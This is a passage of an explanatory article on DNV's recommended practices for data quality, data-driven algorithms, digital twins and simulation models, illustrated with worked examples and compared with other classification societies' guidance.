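# DNV's early recommended practices on data quality, data-driven algorithms, simulation models and digital twins

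## 2017: DNV's recommended practices and the data quality framework (RP-0497)

Between 2017 and 2021, the Norwegian company DNV published four voluntary technical documents on when the operator of a ship, an oil platform or a power grid can trust its data and computer models. DNV traces its work to 1864 and operates in more than 100 countries. It was called DNV GL from its 2013 merger with the German firm Germanischer Lloyd until March 2021 (DNV, 2021).

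One of DNV's main businesses is ship classification. According to IACS's *Classification Societies in a Nutshell* (2022), marine insurers in London started classifying ships some 250 years ago to help them decide which ones to cover. Today, a classification society writes its own technical rules, approves a ship's design plans, surveys the ship during construction and in service, and issues a certificate. It also inspects ships on behalf of the states whose flags they fly.

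Assurance is the general term for such work. It means giving grounds for confidence that a product or process does what someone claims it does. Verification is narrower and uses objective evidence to confirm that something meets its specified requirements. Validation uses objective evidence to confirm that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. For example, a thermometer may meet its maker's specification for accuracy but respond too slowly for the machine it monitors.

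DNV (2011) sorted its technical documents into service specifications (procedural requirements), standards (technical requirements) and recommended practices (guidance). A recommended practice (RP) therefore binds a company only if the company or a regulator adopts it, or a contract includes it. For example, several subsea projects had already made DNV GL's practice on welding subsea equipment a contract reference when it came out, according to World Oil's *New DNV GL recommended practice on subsea welding removes uncertainty, improves quality* (2019). DNV's *Navigate the complexities of digital transformation while upholding trustworthy and responsible standards* states that DNV puts its digital practices through an industry hearing before publishing them.

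| Number | First title | First published |
|---|---|---|
| RP-0497 | Data quality assessment framework | January 2017 |
| RP-0510 | Framework for assurance of data-driven algorithms and models | 2020 |
| RP-A204 | Qualification and assurance of digital twins | October 2020 |
| RP-0513 | Assurance of simulation models | 2021 |

Data-driven models are fitted to data, as in machine learning. A digital twin is a virtual representation of a physical asset, linked to it by data. Both depend on the data that goes into them, and DNV started with data quality.

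The first edition of RP-0497, DNV's *Data quality assessment framework* (2017), is 43 pages long. Its scope statement treats data as an asset that a company should manage much as it manages its ships or rigs. In Oil IT Journal's *Oil IT interview, DNV GL and the Veracity data platform*, DNV GL's Kenneth Vareide said the framework replaced a practice about ten years old and added material on big data, data ownership and security. His colleague Jorgen Kadal said much of the data the company saw was "complete rubbish", with meaningless tag numbers.

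RP-0497 was a free download in 2017, but DNV now asks readers to subscribe to its online library for a copy. The few public sources on the first edition are its scope statement, a trade journal's review, and the brochure and talk in which DNV GL presented its data quality services in 2019. They agree that an assessor measures the quality of the data, grades the organisation that looks after it, and works out the risk of using it.

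### Measuring data against requirements

DNV GL took its idea of quality from ISO 8000-8, an international standard that is still in force. ISO's *Data quality* (2015) distinguishes three kinds:

- Syntactic quality is how far data conforms to its specified syntax, meaning the requirements in its metadata (data that describes other data, such as permitted types and values).
- Semantic quality is how far data corresponds to what it represents.
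- Pragmatic quality is how far users find data suitable and worthwhile for a particular purpose.

An assessor verifies syntactic and semantic quality and validates pragmatic quality. A DNV presentation from 2011 had already sorted metadata quality into the same three categories, four years before ISO published the standard.

ISO has strict requirements for measuring data quality. To measure syntactic quality, the assessor needs a complete set of rules and a formal specification of how the data expresses information. Each rule must come with a definition of how to measure compliance and a description of the problems caused by breaking it, and the assessor must list any unchecked rules. The business, not ISO, sets the pass thresholds for each object it measures.

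DNV's 2019 brochure *Data Quality Services* illustrates semantic quality with a sensor that reads 72 °C when the true temperature should also be 72 °C. Its example of pragmatic quality is a user who needs readings every second but gets them about once a minute. Suppose both examples describe one sensor on a generator bearing. Every record contains a number, a unit and a valid timestamp, so the data passes the syntactic check. A calibrated reference thermometer at the same spot also shows 72 °C, so the data passes the semantic check. It fails the pragmatic check because the readings are too infrequent for the user.

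The assessor then counts the readings. At one a second, 3,600 should arrive each hour, but only 60 do, or 1.7%. If the bearing overheats for 20 seconds, evenly spaced readings a minute apart have a one in three chance of catching it. The feed fails validation for the user who needs data every second, though an engineer who wants the hourly average temperature of a slowly cooling tank could accept one reading a minute.

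A program that checks only the records that arrive will find nothing wrong here, because each of them is sound. Somebody has to specify how many records should arrive, based on the intended use. DNV's *Do you trust your data?* describes a 2019 pilot of sensor-based hull monitoring in which the company's team first set requirements for data quality and then converted them into rules to run on the incoming data. DNV also sold data quality checks as a service. Its Veracity data platform scored datasets on 17 dimensions and displayed the results as a dashboard and heatmap, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Trust in data vital for digitalisation* (2017).

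### Grading the organisation

A measurement describes a dataset on the day of the test. Whether the data will still be good next year depends on the people and systems behind it, so DNV GL included a framework for measuring the maturity of the responsible organisation, that is, how well it is set up to do the task reliably. The 2019 brochure describes a grid of eight areas and five levels. Sandelien (2019), in *Data Quality Improvement*, a talk he gave as a DNV GL data quality specialist, showed the whole grid. Its levels are initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimized. Three of the five give the flavour:

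| Area | Level 1: initial | Level 3: defined | Level 5: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Ad hoc or temporary policies | Enterprise-wide policies | Policies that drive improvement |
| Organisation and people | No formal roles or skills | Enterprise-wide roles and skills | A data management board over improvement work |
| Processes | Ad hoc reactions to problems | Consistent processes across the enterprise | Processes for continuous improvement |
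| Process efficiency | No baseline, no monitoring | Monitoring ahead of business impact | Feedback into continuous improvement |
| Requirement definition | Requirements worked out afterwards by re-engineering | Enterprise-wide requirements, known to staff | Improvements measured against a baseline |
| Metrics and dimensions | Separate metrics for each project | One framework for the enterprise | Metrics that set the baseline for improvement |
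| Architecture, tools and technologies | Ad hoc tools for each project | Enterprise-wide architecture | Tools for a policy-driven improvement cycle |
| Data standards | Inconsistent use | Enterprise-wide use | Continuous improvement of compliance and models |

The 2017 document itself probably contains this grid in some form, but publicly available sources don't confirm it. The scope statement includes a maturity framework but doesn't list its areas or levels. DNV's current services page describes the maturity assessment as part of the framework in RP-0497, but gives the title of the 2023 edition. The trade journal's review lists two existing maturity models among the document's sources, one by the consultant David Loshin and the other CMMI, a widely used scheme for grading organisations' processes. A graded scale of this type is therefore likely, but there is no confirmation that it had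 these eight columns.

In Sandelien's outline of the assessment, the assessor decides which parts of the organisation are in scope, interviews staff, reviews documents, and then analyses the findings and assigns scores. The scores form a baseline. DNV helps the client decide which level it needs, and a gap analysis lists the improvements required to reach that level from the baseline. Not every client needs the fifth level. A company that uses its data for a yearly summary, for example, has little reason to pay for a management board and continuous improvement in all eight areas.

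The assessor of the generator data now wants to know how 3,540 readings an hour could go missing without anyone noticing. Data from such a sensor typically passes through a controller, a control system, a gateway and a historian (a database for time-stamped readings) before it reaches the analyst, and Sandelien showed arrangements in which up to three companies own parts of that chain. His list of faults includes loss of frequency through aggregation or sampling. Suppose the historian stores one reading a minute because nobody told its administrator that the analysts needed more. The company is then at level 1 for requirement definition, and also at level 1 for process efficiency because nobody monitors the number of readings. If it needs level 3 in both, it is two levels short in each. To close the gap, it would have to write down the requirement for everyone in the chain and monitor the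 number of readings so that it notices missing ones before they do any harm.

### The risk of using flawed data

The third part of the framework is a method for choosing which faults to fix, since few companies can fix them all. The assessor analyses the risk of using the data as it is, then ranks the remedies by risk score and the organisation's risk tolerance. In its brochure, DNV GL mentions consequences for brand, economy, business position and opportunities, and elsewhere it adds danger to life, property and the environment.

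The tools come from industrial safety. Oil IT Journal's 2017 review, *DNV GL’s Data Quality Assessment Framework*, names bowtie models, risk matrices and fault trees. A risk matrix scores an event by likelihood and severity. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. A bowtie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, with threats on the left and consequences on the right. Sandelien drew data incidents this way, with preventive barriers between the threats and the incident, and reactive barriers to limit the damage afterwards.

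For the generator, the incident might be that the monitoring program misses a short spell of overheating, and the threat is the historian's storage setting. The likelihood score is high because the setting affects every hour of operation. Severity depends on how people use the feed. The company may accept the fault if the feed only supplies a monthly efficiency report, but if engineers rely on it to decide when to stop the machine, the missed overheating could ruin the bearing.

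One preventive barrier would be an alarm whenever fewer than, say, 3,500 readings arrive in an hour. Another would be data quality targets in the service contract, which Sandelien recommends in general. A reactive barrier could be a temperature switch that stops the generator directly, whatever the data feed shows. All these scores depend on the company's own judgement of likelihood and harm, and a company that has never noticed the missing readings has little basis for judging either.

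### The objection from Oil IT Journal

Oil IT Journal's reviewer was not much impressed, finding the document formalistic and suggesting that some readers would consider the risk analysis "scope creep". The reviewer also thought that tying data quality to information security made the field extremely broad. The main complaint was that the document was too abstract. In navigation data, for instance, errors tend to be deep inside the data, and spotting and fixing them may take domain knowledge. A high-level model with maturity scores could then give a false sense of security.

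In his interview with the same journal, Kadal said that even a slight time shift can make data from rotating equipment useless. Such a shift can pass every syntactic rule, since each timestamp is legal. The framework classes it as a semantic error, but detecting it requires someone who knows how the machine behaves, or at least a check that draws on such knowledge. Jung and Seyferth (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, found the same difficulty in two other families of international standards, where the metric for syntactic accuracy counts the accurate values without stating how to decide that a value is accurate. They turned 20 such metrics into working software, but also identified a class that needs human judgement and can't be automated.

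RP-0497 states in its scope that it gives no details on how to check data quality in each context, which is what the reviewer found missing. The criticism therefore concerns something outside the document's scope, but a company still can't develop a working set of checks from RP-0497 alone. DNV now advises clients to define good quality for each use case and leaves it to domain experts to consider the risk of using poor data.

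In 2017, as the reviewer noted, DNV's guidance on sensor systems and time series was not public. In February 2021 the company published RP-0317, *Assurance of sensor systems*. Under it, the assessor first examines one installation's technical requirements, the ways it can fail and the quality its data must have, then assesses the organisation. An engineer following RP-0317 would have reason to check the historian's settings directly, instead of inferring a problem from interviews.

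The second edition, DNV's *Assurance of data collection and transmission in sensor systems* (2023), states in its scope that confidence in the infrastructure's ability to keep producing good data requires knowledge of both organisational maturity and system design and monitoring. This comes close to granting the reviewer's point, because a good maturity grade is not enough by itself. RP-0317 also covers only sensor infrastructure, so a company whose problems lie in maintenance records typed by technicians still has to find its own experts.

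The worry about false security is harder to settle because that would require comparing organisations' maturity grades with the error rates in their data, and DNV GL offered no such comparison in its 2019 brochure or talk. Until someone makes one, it seems safest to treat a high grade as evidence of good habits and to keep measuring the data.

### Data for AI, and a second classification society

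DNV reissued RP-0497 in 2023 under a new title, and in September 2024 it applied the framework to artificial intelligence. DNV's *Building trust in data for AI* keeps the three kinds of quality and the split between verification and validation. It advises drawing up a checklist of criteria and thresholds for each intended use of data, which may have to change when the use does. This matters for AI because much of the data was collected for another purpose. For example, engineers install sensors to control a machine, and years later someone uses the stored readings to train a model that predicts breakdowns. If that model were trained on the generator's data, its training set would include few of the short temperature peaks it most needs to learn from.

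DNV also lists qualities to consider for machine learning. Accuracy, completeness and consistency are familiar, but the list adds bias and data volume, which an assessor can judge only for a whole dataset and against a use. That makes them pragmatic questions in ISO's terms, and DNV's article gives no test or threshold for either. ISO 8000, the standard beneath the framework, is of limited help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that ISO 8000 was not written for training data, and that newer tools such as datasheets, which document how a dataset came about, fill part of the gap. In 2024 DNV also offered a survey of whether an organisation is ready for AI, which includes data quality and management among its criteria but again assesses the organisation more than the data.

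The *Guidelines on Data Quality Assessment* (2025) from the Indian Register of Shipping, another classification society, have much the same structure as RP-0497. They also have three parts, on measurement, management and risk, and use the same definitions from ISO 8000-8. The similarity may come as much from shared standards as from DNV's example. For management, the Indian Register uses the plan-do-check-act cycle, a standard loop for improving a process, instead of DNV's maturity grid.

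The Indian guideline is also narrower and more practical. It concentrates on time series from ships' sensors and automation systems, and includes details that DNV left out of RP-0497, including counts of empty values, checks on minimum and maximum, frequency distributions and sample code. Under the guideline, software normally checks syntax across the entire dataset, assessors verify semantic quality on statistical samples, and users judge pragmatic quality through questionnaires and feedback. One of its quality dimensions, continuity, requires data to arrive as often as operations and regulations demand, a requirement the generator's sensor would fail.

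## 2020: data-driven algorithms (RP-0510) and digital twins (RP-A204)

A model trained on good data can still be bad. Suppose the company repairs its generator feed, collects two years of readings and fits a model to predict every hour whether the bearing will fail within a week. If the bearing failed once in that time, only 168 of the 17,520 hours fell in the week before the failure. A useless model that never predicts failure would therefore be right 99% of the time.

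DNV GL wrote RP-0510 for data-driven models like this one. Engineers can check a model built from the laws of physics against those laws, but a fitted model is based only on its data. In *Towards trustworthy industrial AI systems*, Irvine summarises DNV's wider argument that physical constraints limit the complexity of mechanical systems, while software can easily become too complex for people to understand, and AI makes this worse. Many AI algorithms are also black boxes, meaning that nobody can readily see how they reach an answer. He proposes ordinary quality assurance, with more rigour where errors are more likely or would do more harm.

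According to DNV, an assessor can use RP-0510 to examine the development process, the model itself and the risks of using it as intended. For the generator, the assessor might ask whether the developers kept some failures back for testing. With only one failure on record, they could not both train and test on failures. To assess the model, the assessor would count the failures it caught and the false alarms it raised. The risk depends on how people use the predictions. A missed failure may do little harm if engineers still inspect the bearing every week, but a great deal if the model has replaced the inspections.

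The practice also applies after release. According to E&P, an oil industry magazine, it covers how a company makes, tests, deploys, maintains and monitors data-driven tools. Monitoring matters because a model can go out of date even if nobody changes it, for instance when technicians fit a different make of bearing.

The full text of RP-0510 requires a subscription, and no public source describes its steps, the roles it assigns or any risk classes. Its reference list in GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, includes DNV's scheme for approving service suppliers, DNV's classification rules for mobile offshore units in operation, and RP-0497. DNV may therefore have had suppliers to classed ships and rigs in mind, but the list doesn't show how the documents relate to each other.

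### From unproven hardware to digital twins

A digital twin usually combines several models with a stream of data from the asset. In October 2019, for example, Kongsberg Digital signed a $10.5 million contract to digitalise the Nyhamna gas plant in Norway. E&P reported that the twin would reflect the plant's status in real time and let the operator simulate different scenarios. The buyer of a digital twin has to trust the data, the models and the supplier's ability to keep both up to date.

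DNV GL already had a recommended practice, RP-A203, for qualifying technology with no track record. It first appeared more than 20 years before the twin project, and the industry had used it on hundreds of technologies. Qualification means showing with evidence that a new technology meets its specification within stated limits. A DNV flyer (2021) gives the example of a new high-pressure pipeline made of polymer composite. Nobody has decades of experience with such a pipe, so the team identifies its main risks and uncertainties, then produces enough traceable evidence to be acceptably confident that it will work.

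A digital twin is harder to qualify than a pipe because its software, its data and the asset it represents keep changing. According to Egypt Oil & Gas' *Trustworthy Digital Twins Power A More Efficient Future*, a twin would have to hold valid information and predict performance accurately, within defined limits and to a stated level of confidence, and keep doing so.

DNV GL adapted the method with TechnipFMC, a subsea equipment supplier, and first piloted it on two subsea developments. According to DNV's *A scalable and broadly accepted methodology will benefit all parties*, the method had to suit agile software development, grow with the twin, and be acceptable enough for suppliers and buyers to refer to it in their dealings. In April 2020 DNV GL invited others to take part, as Offshore Engineer's *Are O&G Digital Twins Useful?* (2020) reported. DNV says the pilots covered ten projects by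 the time of the launch, with companies including Aker BP, Kongsberg Digital and NOV Offshore Cranes. Its launch statement includes no results from the pilots.

The first edition, DNV's *Qualification and assurance of digital twins* (2020), is dated 1 October 2020 and runs to 87 pages. Its scope statement lists four topics:

- the maturity of the organisations that develop and maintain the twin
- the quality of the twin
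- the risk of relying on the information it provides
- its operation and maintenance

DNV defines a digital twin as a virtual representation of a system or asset that uses integrated models and data to calculate the system's states and make information about it available, to support decisions over its life cycle. Eriksson adds in *Quality Assurance of Digital Twins* that the concept has three parts: the asset, the virtual representation and the connection between them.

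DNV's wording matters because companies use the term "digital twin" loosely. *Digital Twins in Wind Energy* (Stadtmann, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023) collects a dozen definitions, including one from Microsoft that requires an "exact replica" of a physical object. An exact replica of an oil platform is impossible, and an assessor could never confirm that a company had built one. Under DNV's definition, a twin supports decisions, so an assessor can test it on those decisions.

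### One functional element, step by step

DNV therefore divides a twin into functional elements, each of which supports one decision. The fullest public account of how to qualify one comes from Egypt Oil & Gas in early 2020, several months before RP-A204 was published, so the steps in the final document may differ. As an example, suppose the company wants a twin of its generator.

The team starts with the need, which here is to avoid unplanned power cuts. It then identifies the decision to be made, which is whether to stop the generator now or run it until the next planned maintenance. This rules out much attractive but unnecessary work, such as a detailed 3D model of the engine room.

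The team then specifies the types, quality and number of data sources the decision requires. It might need one temperature reading a second from the bearing, along with vibration and electrical load. RP-0497 supplies the checks at this stage, including its grading of the organisation that manages the data. The old feed of one reading a minute would fail at this stage, before anyone spent money on a model.

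The team assesses feasibility repeatedly as the element develops. An early review might find too few recorded failures to fit a model, which would favour a physical model of how the bearing heats up. If the team uses a fitted model instead, RP-0510 supplies the checks on the algorithm. Finally, the team validates the element, for example by running it alongside the existing maintenance routine and comparing its advice with what engineers find when they open the machine.

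Validation shows that the element worked during the trial, but the operator also needs to know whether it works today. DNV therefore added a quality indicator, which is based on continuous checks of the data, the algorithms and the twin's output, and on periodic assessments of the functional elements and of changes to the asset. Egypt Oil & Gas gives two reasons for having both: a sensor may have stopped unnoticed, or somebody may have modified the machine without updating the virtual model.

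For the generator, the automated part might turn the indicator red when too many readings are missing or when predicted and measured temperatures differ by more than 2 °C. If technicians fit a bearing that runs at the same temperature but wears out twice as fast, every automated check will still pass, but the twin will forecast twice the bearing's actual remaining life. Someone has to compare the maintenance records with the model to find the error, so the reliability of a green indicator depends on the latest audit.

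Björklund, Lundteigen and Haugen (2023) write in *Life-cycle Considerations for Trusting a Digital Twin for Safety Demonstrations* that, under the 2020 edition, the effort a company puts into this work should be proportional to the consequences if the twin supports a wrong decision. They add that, for safety-critical systems, the edition also refers to the requirements of the relevant safety standards.

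A well-qualified twin can still fail if nobody uses it properly. Before DNV published RP-A204, Roy Ruså of Petoro, which manages the Norwegian state's oil and gas holdings, told E&P that companies paid too little attention to preparing the people who would work with a twin. The final document does cover organisations, and DNV says it is partly meant to evaluate whether a company is ready to work with a twin.

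### From descriptive to autonomous twins

A digital twin that displays a temperature needs less scrutiny than one that can stop the generator. Eriksson says DNV proposed levels of sophistication, from descriptive through diagnostic and predictive to fully automated, to set clear quality requirements. Researchers commonly use a longer version with six numbered levels. The descriptions below follow Menges and Rasheed's *Digital Twin for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (2024), with the generator added as an illustration.

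| Level | What the twin does | On the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0: standalone | Models the asset without needing a data link, sometimes before it exists | Compares bearing designs |
| 1: descriptive | Shows the asset's current state from live data | Displays bearing temperature |
| 2: diagnostic | Assesses its condition and detects faults | Flags heat that the load can't explain |
| 3: predictive | Forecasts its future state | Estimates the days left before failure |
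| 4: prescriptive | Compares scenarios and recommends an action | Advises running at half load until Thursday |
| 5: autonomous | Controls the asset | Reduces the load without an operator |

It is not entirely clear whether the six-level scale comes from DNV. Menges and Rasheed write that DNV first proposed it in the 2020 edition of RP-A204 and that Stadtmann and colleagues later refined it. Stadtmann and colleagues, who include two DNV employees, say only that they expanded on a scale used in RP-A204 and in two earlier research papers. One of those papers, *Geometric Change Detection in Digital Twins using 3D Machine Learning* by Sundby, Rasheed and colleagues (2021), appeared less than six months after DNV's publication. It shows all six levels, numbered 0 to 5, but cites no source where it introduces them.

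Adil Rasheed is an author of all three papers. He credits DNV with a scale that his own group made popular, which is fairly good evidence that it came from DNV. DNV's public descriptions contain most of the same terms in the same order, but none of them shows the numbers or a separate level 0. The basic progression probably comes from DNV, while the exact six-level form could be DNV's or the researchers' own. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) still uses the scale.

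A twin at a higher level can do more, but it isn't necessarily more reliable, and the company may not need it. *The Evolution of Digital Twins* classes weather forecasting as predictive because forecasters can't act on the weather, and few people would call it a failure for that reason. Higher levels also depend on the lower ones. Menges and Rasheed warn that at level 5, a weakness in a lower level could lead the twin to misread the situation and damage the asset. DNV treats a twin as a collection of elements, so one twin can contain elements at several levels, each with its own need for assurance.

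Most companies have stayed cautious about digital twins. DNV's *A proven path to maximizing trust, confidence and returns* reports that the company's clients mainly used them as an extra source of information for less critical decisions.

### What compliance means: Cognite and VisCo

On 30 March 2023, DNV issued a statement that Cognite Data Fusion complied with RP-A204. According to DNV, it was the first software platform to do so. Cognite, an industrial software company, pursued the assessment jointly with Aker BP, which was using the platform for its Yggdrasil oil and gas development. The platform gathers data from different sources and organises it for use in digital twins.

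DNV listed 16 aspects that it had examined in an exchange published by Oil IT Journal (2023). They fall roughly into four groups:

- **Risk:** confidence level (how much assurance a model needs), risk assessment process and cybersecurity.
- **Software:** off-the-shelf components, development maturity, verification and validation, assurance of the twin platform, and platform architecture.
- **Data:** data quality indicators, the asset information model, data and its quality, and sensor systems.
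- **Organisation:** operational assurance, management process, change management and organisational maturity.

The assessors interviewed stakeholders, reviewed documents, watched demonstrations and carried out audits. The review was broad, but DNV's answer gives no pass marks or results for any of the 16 aspects. The subject of the assessment, Cognite Data Fusion, is a platform on which companies build twins. If the generator's owner built its twin there, the owner could reasonably rely on the assessment of the platform's cybersecurity but would still have to show that its own bearing model worked.

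Oil IT Journal asked in *Cognite Data Fusion compliant with DNV RP A204* what "compliance" meant when DNV had both written the practice and certified the user, and whether DNV was taking on any of the risk. DNV replied that its contract with Cognite governed its liability for the assessment, and that contracts between Cognite and its clients would govern the risks and warranties of using the platform. It took responsibility for the work it had done.

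The dual role is normal for a classification society, which certifies ships against its own rules. The answer on liability matters more to a buyer, because an operator that lost a generator after following a bad recommendation from a digital twin would have to look first to its contract with the software supplier. The statement is evidence that competent people examined the platform, but it does not replace a warranty.

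An earlier assessment shows how much such statements can differ. DNV's *Assurance Statement issued to VisCo AS, Norway* (2021) concerns VCOG, a system that combines 3D models, photographs, diagrams and other data about an asset in one visual environment. DNV validated claims about what the system could do "based on evidence provided by the owner", and independently assessed how well VisCo was set up to develop and maintain it. The statement covered the system as it stood on 29 October 2021 and expired at the end of 2023. According to Digital Twin Hub, DNV also assessed the system's technology readiness level, a standard measure of how close a technology is to routine use.

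DNV assessed Cognite's platform against the requirements in RP-A204, but it assessed VisCo's product against claims about that product. DNV's *Assurance of digital twin solutions* describes the claims-based approach as a service that helps vendors build market credibility, with optional regular reassessment. A buyer learns something useful from a claim that has passed an outside check. But if a vendor claims only that its system displays data clearly, the assessment will not show whether the data is right. A buyer should therefore read the list of claims before relying on the assurance mark.

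### How often to qualify a safety twin again

Björklund and colleagues raise a more technical objection, about what should happen after the first qualification. One of them, Haugen, works at DNV, so the criticism comes partly from inside the company. They use a theoretical case of a seabed battery for a safety valve on an oil or gas well. The valve needs power to close, and the battery must provide it if the supply from the surface fails. Control software estimates the battery's charge and health and keeps its cells in balance. If the software overestimates the charge, the valve could stay open in an emergency.

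Engineers can't test every possible fault on a real battery, so they connect the control software to a digital twin of one. In each test, they set the battery's physical properties, such as internal resistance, and add faults like a drifting sensor and communication problems like lost data. They compare the simulated result with the safety requirements. If the simulated battery violates a requirement, the test stops and records the combination of conditions that caused it. If it comes close, the next test uses worse conditions. They continue until they have tested enough to satisfy IEC 61508, the international standard for this kind of safety system.

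As the authors read it, DNV's practice suggests requalification and continuous assurance, which implies that the twin is continuously changing. They argue that a twin used for safety demonstrations doesn't need this, and that updates after particular events or at set intervals suit it better. Suppose the real battery's voltage falls below the twin's prediction. The cause might be higher resistance or lost capacity, and it can be very hard to tell which. For testing the software, this matters little as long as the software stays safe in both cases. The authors would repeat the qualification only when a change introduces behaviour that the twin can't yet reproduce:

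| Change | Example | Qualify again? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery drifts from the twin | Higher internal resistance | No |
| Like-for-like replacement | New cells of the same kind | No |
| New type of hardware | Circuit that moves charge between cells | Yes |
| Software tuning | Adjusted estimate of charge | No |
| New software function | Detection of internal short circuits | Yes |

The argument is convincing for this use, but it depends heavily on the first qualification. The system has a design life of more than 25 years. If the engineers tested resistances up to twice the original value and the battery's resistance later tripled, the earlier tests would no longer cover it, so somebody has to keep watching for such deviations. The paper proposes detecting them with a second twin, connected to the working battery, with a threshold that triggers an update. The scheme had not yet been tried on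 a real system.

The disagreement with DNV may also be smaller than it looks. In the early account of the method, data, algorithms and output were checked continuously, while the functional elements were assessed periodically. The bearing twin needs those continuous checks because an engineer may act on its advice the same day. The battery twin tests software before it is installed, so an out-of-date reading does less harm.

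How often to check a twin thus depends on its use, so a general document can give only limited guidance. *Digital twin qualification for maintenance*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), where Björklund and Lundteigen work, makes a similar point about maintenance. It describes RP-A204 as a general instruction for a broad range of twins, and argues that those used to diagnose faults, predict failures and plan repairs need their own specialised method.

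## 2021: simulation models (RP-0513)

Engineers who test safety software on a simulated battery need to know that the simulation behaves like a real battery. DNV wrote RP-0513, *Assurance of simulation models* (1 June 2021, 97 pages), for this kind of model. It covers only models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and leaves data-driven models to RP-0510.

The scope statement doesn't explain the split, but one plausible reason is that a specialist can dispute a physical model's assumptions before anyone writes code.

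The border between physical and data-driven models is not always clear. *Modularized simulation to manage complex systems throughout the lifetime* (Eisinger, Rostock and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who simulate the airflow around one wind turbine in detail. That simulation is too slow for a whole wind farm, so they fit a fast substitute, called a surrogate model, to its results. The surrogate is data-driven even though all its data came from a physical model. Going by the scope statement, RP-0513 would cover the detailed model and RP-0510 the surrogate, so a wind farm study might need both.

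### Setting the confidence level

The work starts with the risk of using the model for a particular purpose. Suppose a company simulates a ship's crane to decide which lifts are safe in which weather. If the simulation shows a dangerous lift to be safe, the crew may discover the error during a trial, or only when the load hits the deck. If it shows a safe lift to be dangerous, the ship waits unnecessarily for better weather. Eisinger and colleagues, all of DNV, count both errors as failures of the model, though they say the first may be more critical.

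Risk assessments often multiply likelihood by consequence, but Eisinger and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate how likely a simulation model is to fail. An assessor can count missing sensor readings, but a new crane model has no record of failures. They therefore assess the risk of "the model fooling the user" by replacing likelihood with uncertainty about whether the model represents the relevant parts of reality.

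The result is the model's confidence level. The name is easy to misread, because a model at level 4 needs the most assurance and hasn't necessarily earned any confidence yet. DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations*, a set of slides for a 2025 conference, gives the full matrix:

| Uncertainty about the model | Minor consequences | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
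| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |

Each step towards higher uncertainty or worse consequences adds one level. "Not trusted" takes the place of a level 5. Presumably no amount of checking would justify using a model with that rating for its intended purpose until the team reduced the uncertainty or the possible harm.

DNV used a ship's crane as a case study but gave it no score in the slides, so the ratings and levels here are only an illustration. A dropped load could kill someone, which the company rates as a severe consequence. Its engineers understand cranes but have never modelled this one, so they rate the uncertainty as medium. With these ratings, the model needs level 3. If the manufacturer then supplies detailed measurements and the engineers find that a similar model predicted earlier lifts well, they might change the uncertainty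 rating to low. The consequence would still be severe, but the model would need only level 2.

DNV names eight factors that shape the uncertainty:

- strength of knowledge
- model size
- model complexity
- modelling variability
- novelty of the design
- novelty of the application
- accuracy of the input data
- numerical accuracy

The slides give no weights or formula for combining them, so this step takes judgement. Suppose the crane is a familiar design and the model is small, but the company wants to use it in Arctic waters with poor wind data. One engineer could reasonably call the uncertainty medium and another high. In most columns their disagreement changes the level by one, but in the last column it determines whether the company may use the model at all. Rating the consequences also takes judgement, though companies have more practice at it.

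A supplier has an incentive to choose the lower rating because it means less work. It would therefore be sensible to have someone else set the level, or at least to record the reason for each factor so that others can challenge it.

### A different scale from the American Bureau of Shipping

The *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024), from the American classification society ABS, also match the effort to the risk. ABS rates the risk as low, medium or high by combining the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision.

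In RP-0513's sample method, a model scores 0 for influence if it only informs people, 1 if it recommends a decision and 2 if it decides by itself. The assessor doubles this score, adds 2, and subtracts up to 2 points for other evidence, such as data from a similar system. If the crane simulation recommends lifts and the planners have limited data from similar cranes, the total is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which is medium influence. Combined with high consequences, this gives the model high criticality. If the simulation only informed the planners, the total would be 1 and the criticality would fall to medium.

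A company can thus reduce the effort under ABS's method by relying less on the model, while under DNV's it can do so by learning more about the model. DNV's matrix has no separate axis for reliance, though a team could consider it when rating the consequences. ABS leaves the model's complexity out of its matrix but notes that complex models usually take more work to check. ABS also recommends a new assessment for each use, because earlier checks may not be enough for a more critical one. The same follows from DNV's matrix. For example, a crane model that passed at level 1 for choosing between two cranes in a brochure would need more evidence before anyone used it to plan a lift.

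### Comparing the supplier with the level

Once the team knows the level, it assesses the maturity of the model's supplier and compares the two. The supplier matters because confidence in a model's untested cases depends partly on how carefully the supplier works. A crane model with five inputs that can each take ten values, for example, has 100,000 input combinations, and nobody will compare them all with a real crane.

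DNV's public material does not include the maturity scale or explain what a company should do when a supplier falls short. The company could presumably help the supplier improve, check the model more thoroughly or choose another supplier.

SEACo (Safer, Easier and more Accurate Co-simulations) is a Norwegian research project that the institute SINTEF started with DNV and others in September 2021. Aukra Maritime was to supply the crane model, but SINTEF's *SEACo Status Report 2* describes the company as "rather inexperienced" in assurance and in packaging models for others to use. Partly for this reason, DNV decided to build a basic crane model itself and share it with Aukra. It also wanted full access to the code and a chance to try out RP-0513. The company that knows a machine best may have little experience of assuring models, and a buyer usually can't ask DNV to write the model instead.

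### The design contract

The team records what it expects of the model in a design contract. DNV lists seven parts, shown here with the crane as an invented example:

| Part | What the team records | For the crane |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The goal and intended uses | Planning lifts between two ships |
| System boundary | Outside influences, internal physics, inputs and outputs | Wind and hull motion go in, load position comes out |
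| Requirements | Accuracy, computing time, valid input ranges, data quality and warnings | Position within 0.5 m, in wind up to 15 m/s |
| Modelling concept | Techniques, modules and available component models | Rigid booms that obey Newton's laws |
| Assumptions | Main assumptions and limitations, and the data needed for validation | The wire doesn't stretch |
| Risk analysis | Ways the model could give wrong results, and the confidence level | Underestimated swing; level 3 |
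| Validation | Requirements for the test plan, suitable data, and results to compare with | Recorded lifts by the same type of crane |

The requirements include a warning when the model is operating outside its qualified range. If a planner enters a wind speed of 20 m/s, the crane model should display this warning with its result. Otherwise, a planner who had never read the contract could trust the result without question.

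The contract is more useful if it is packaged with the model. SEACo distributes its models as functional mock-up units, a standard format in which a description file lists a model's inputs and outputs. SINTEF's *SEACo Status Report 3* describes DNV's work on tools to add other information needed for assurance, such as the risk analysis.

### Three links from reality to software

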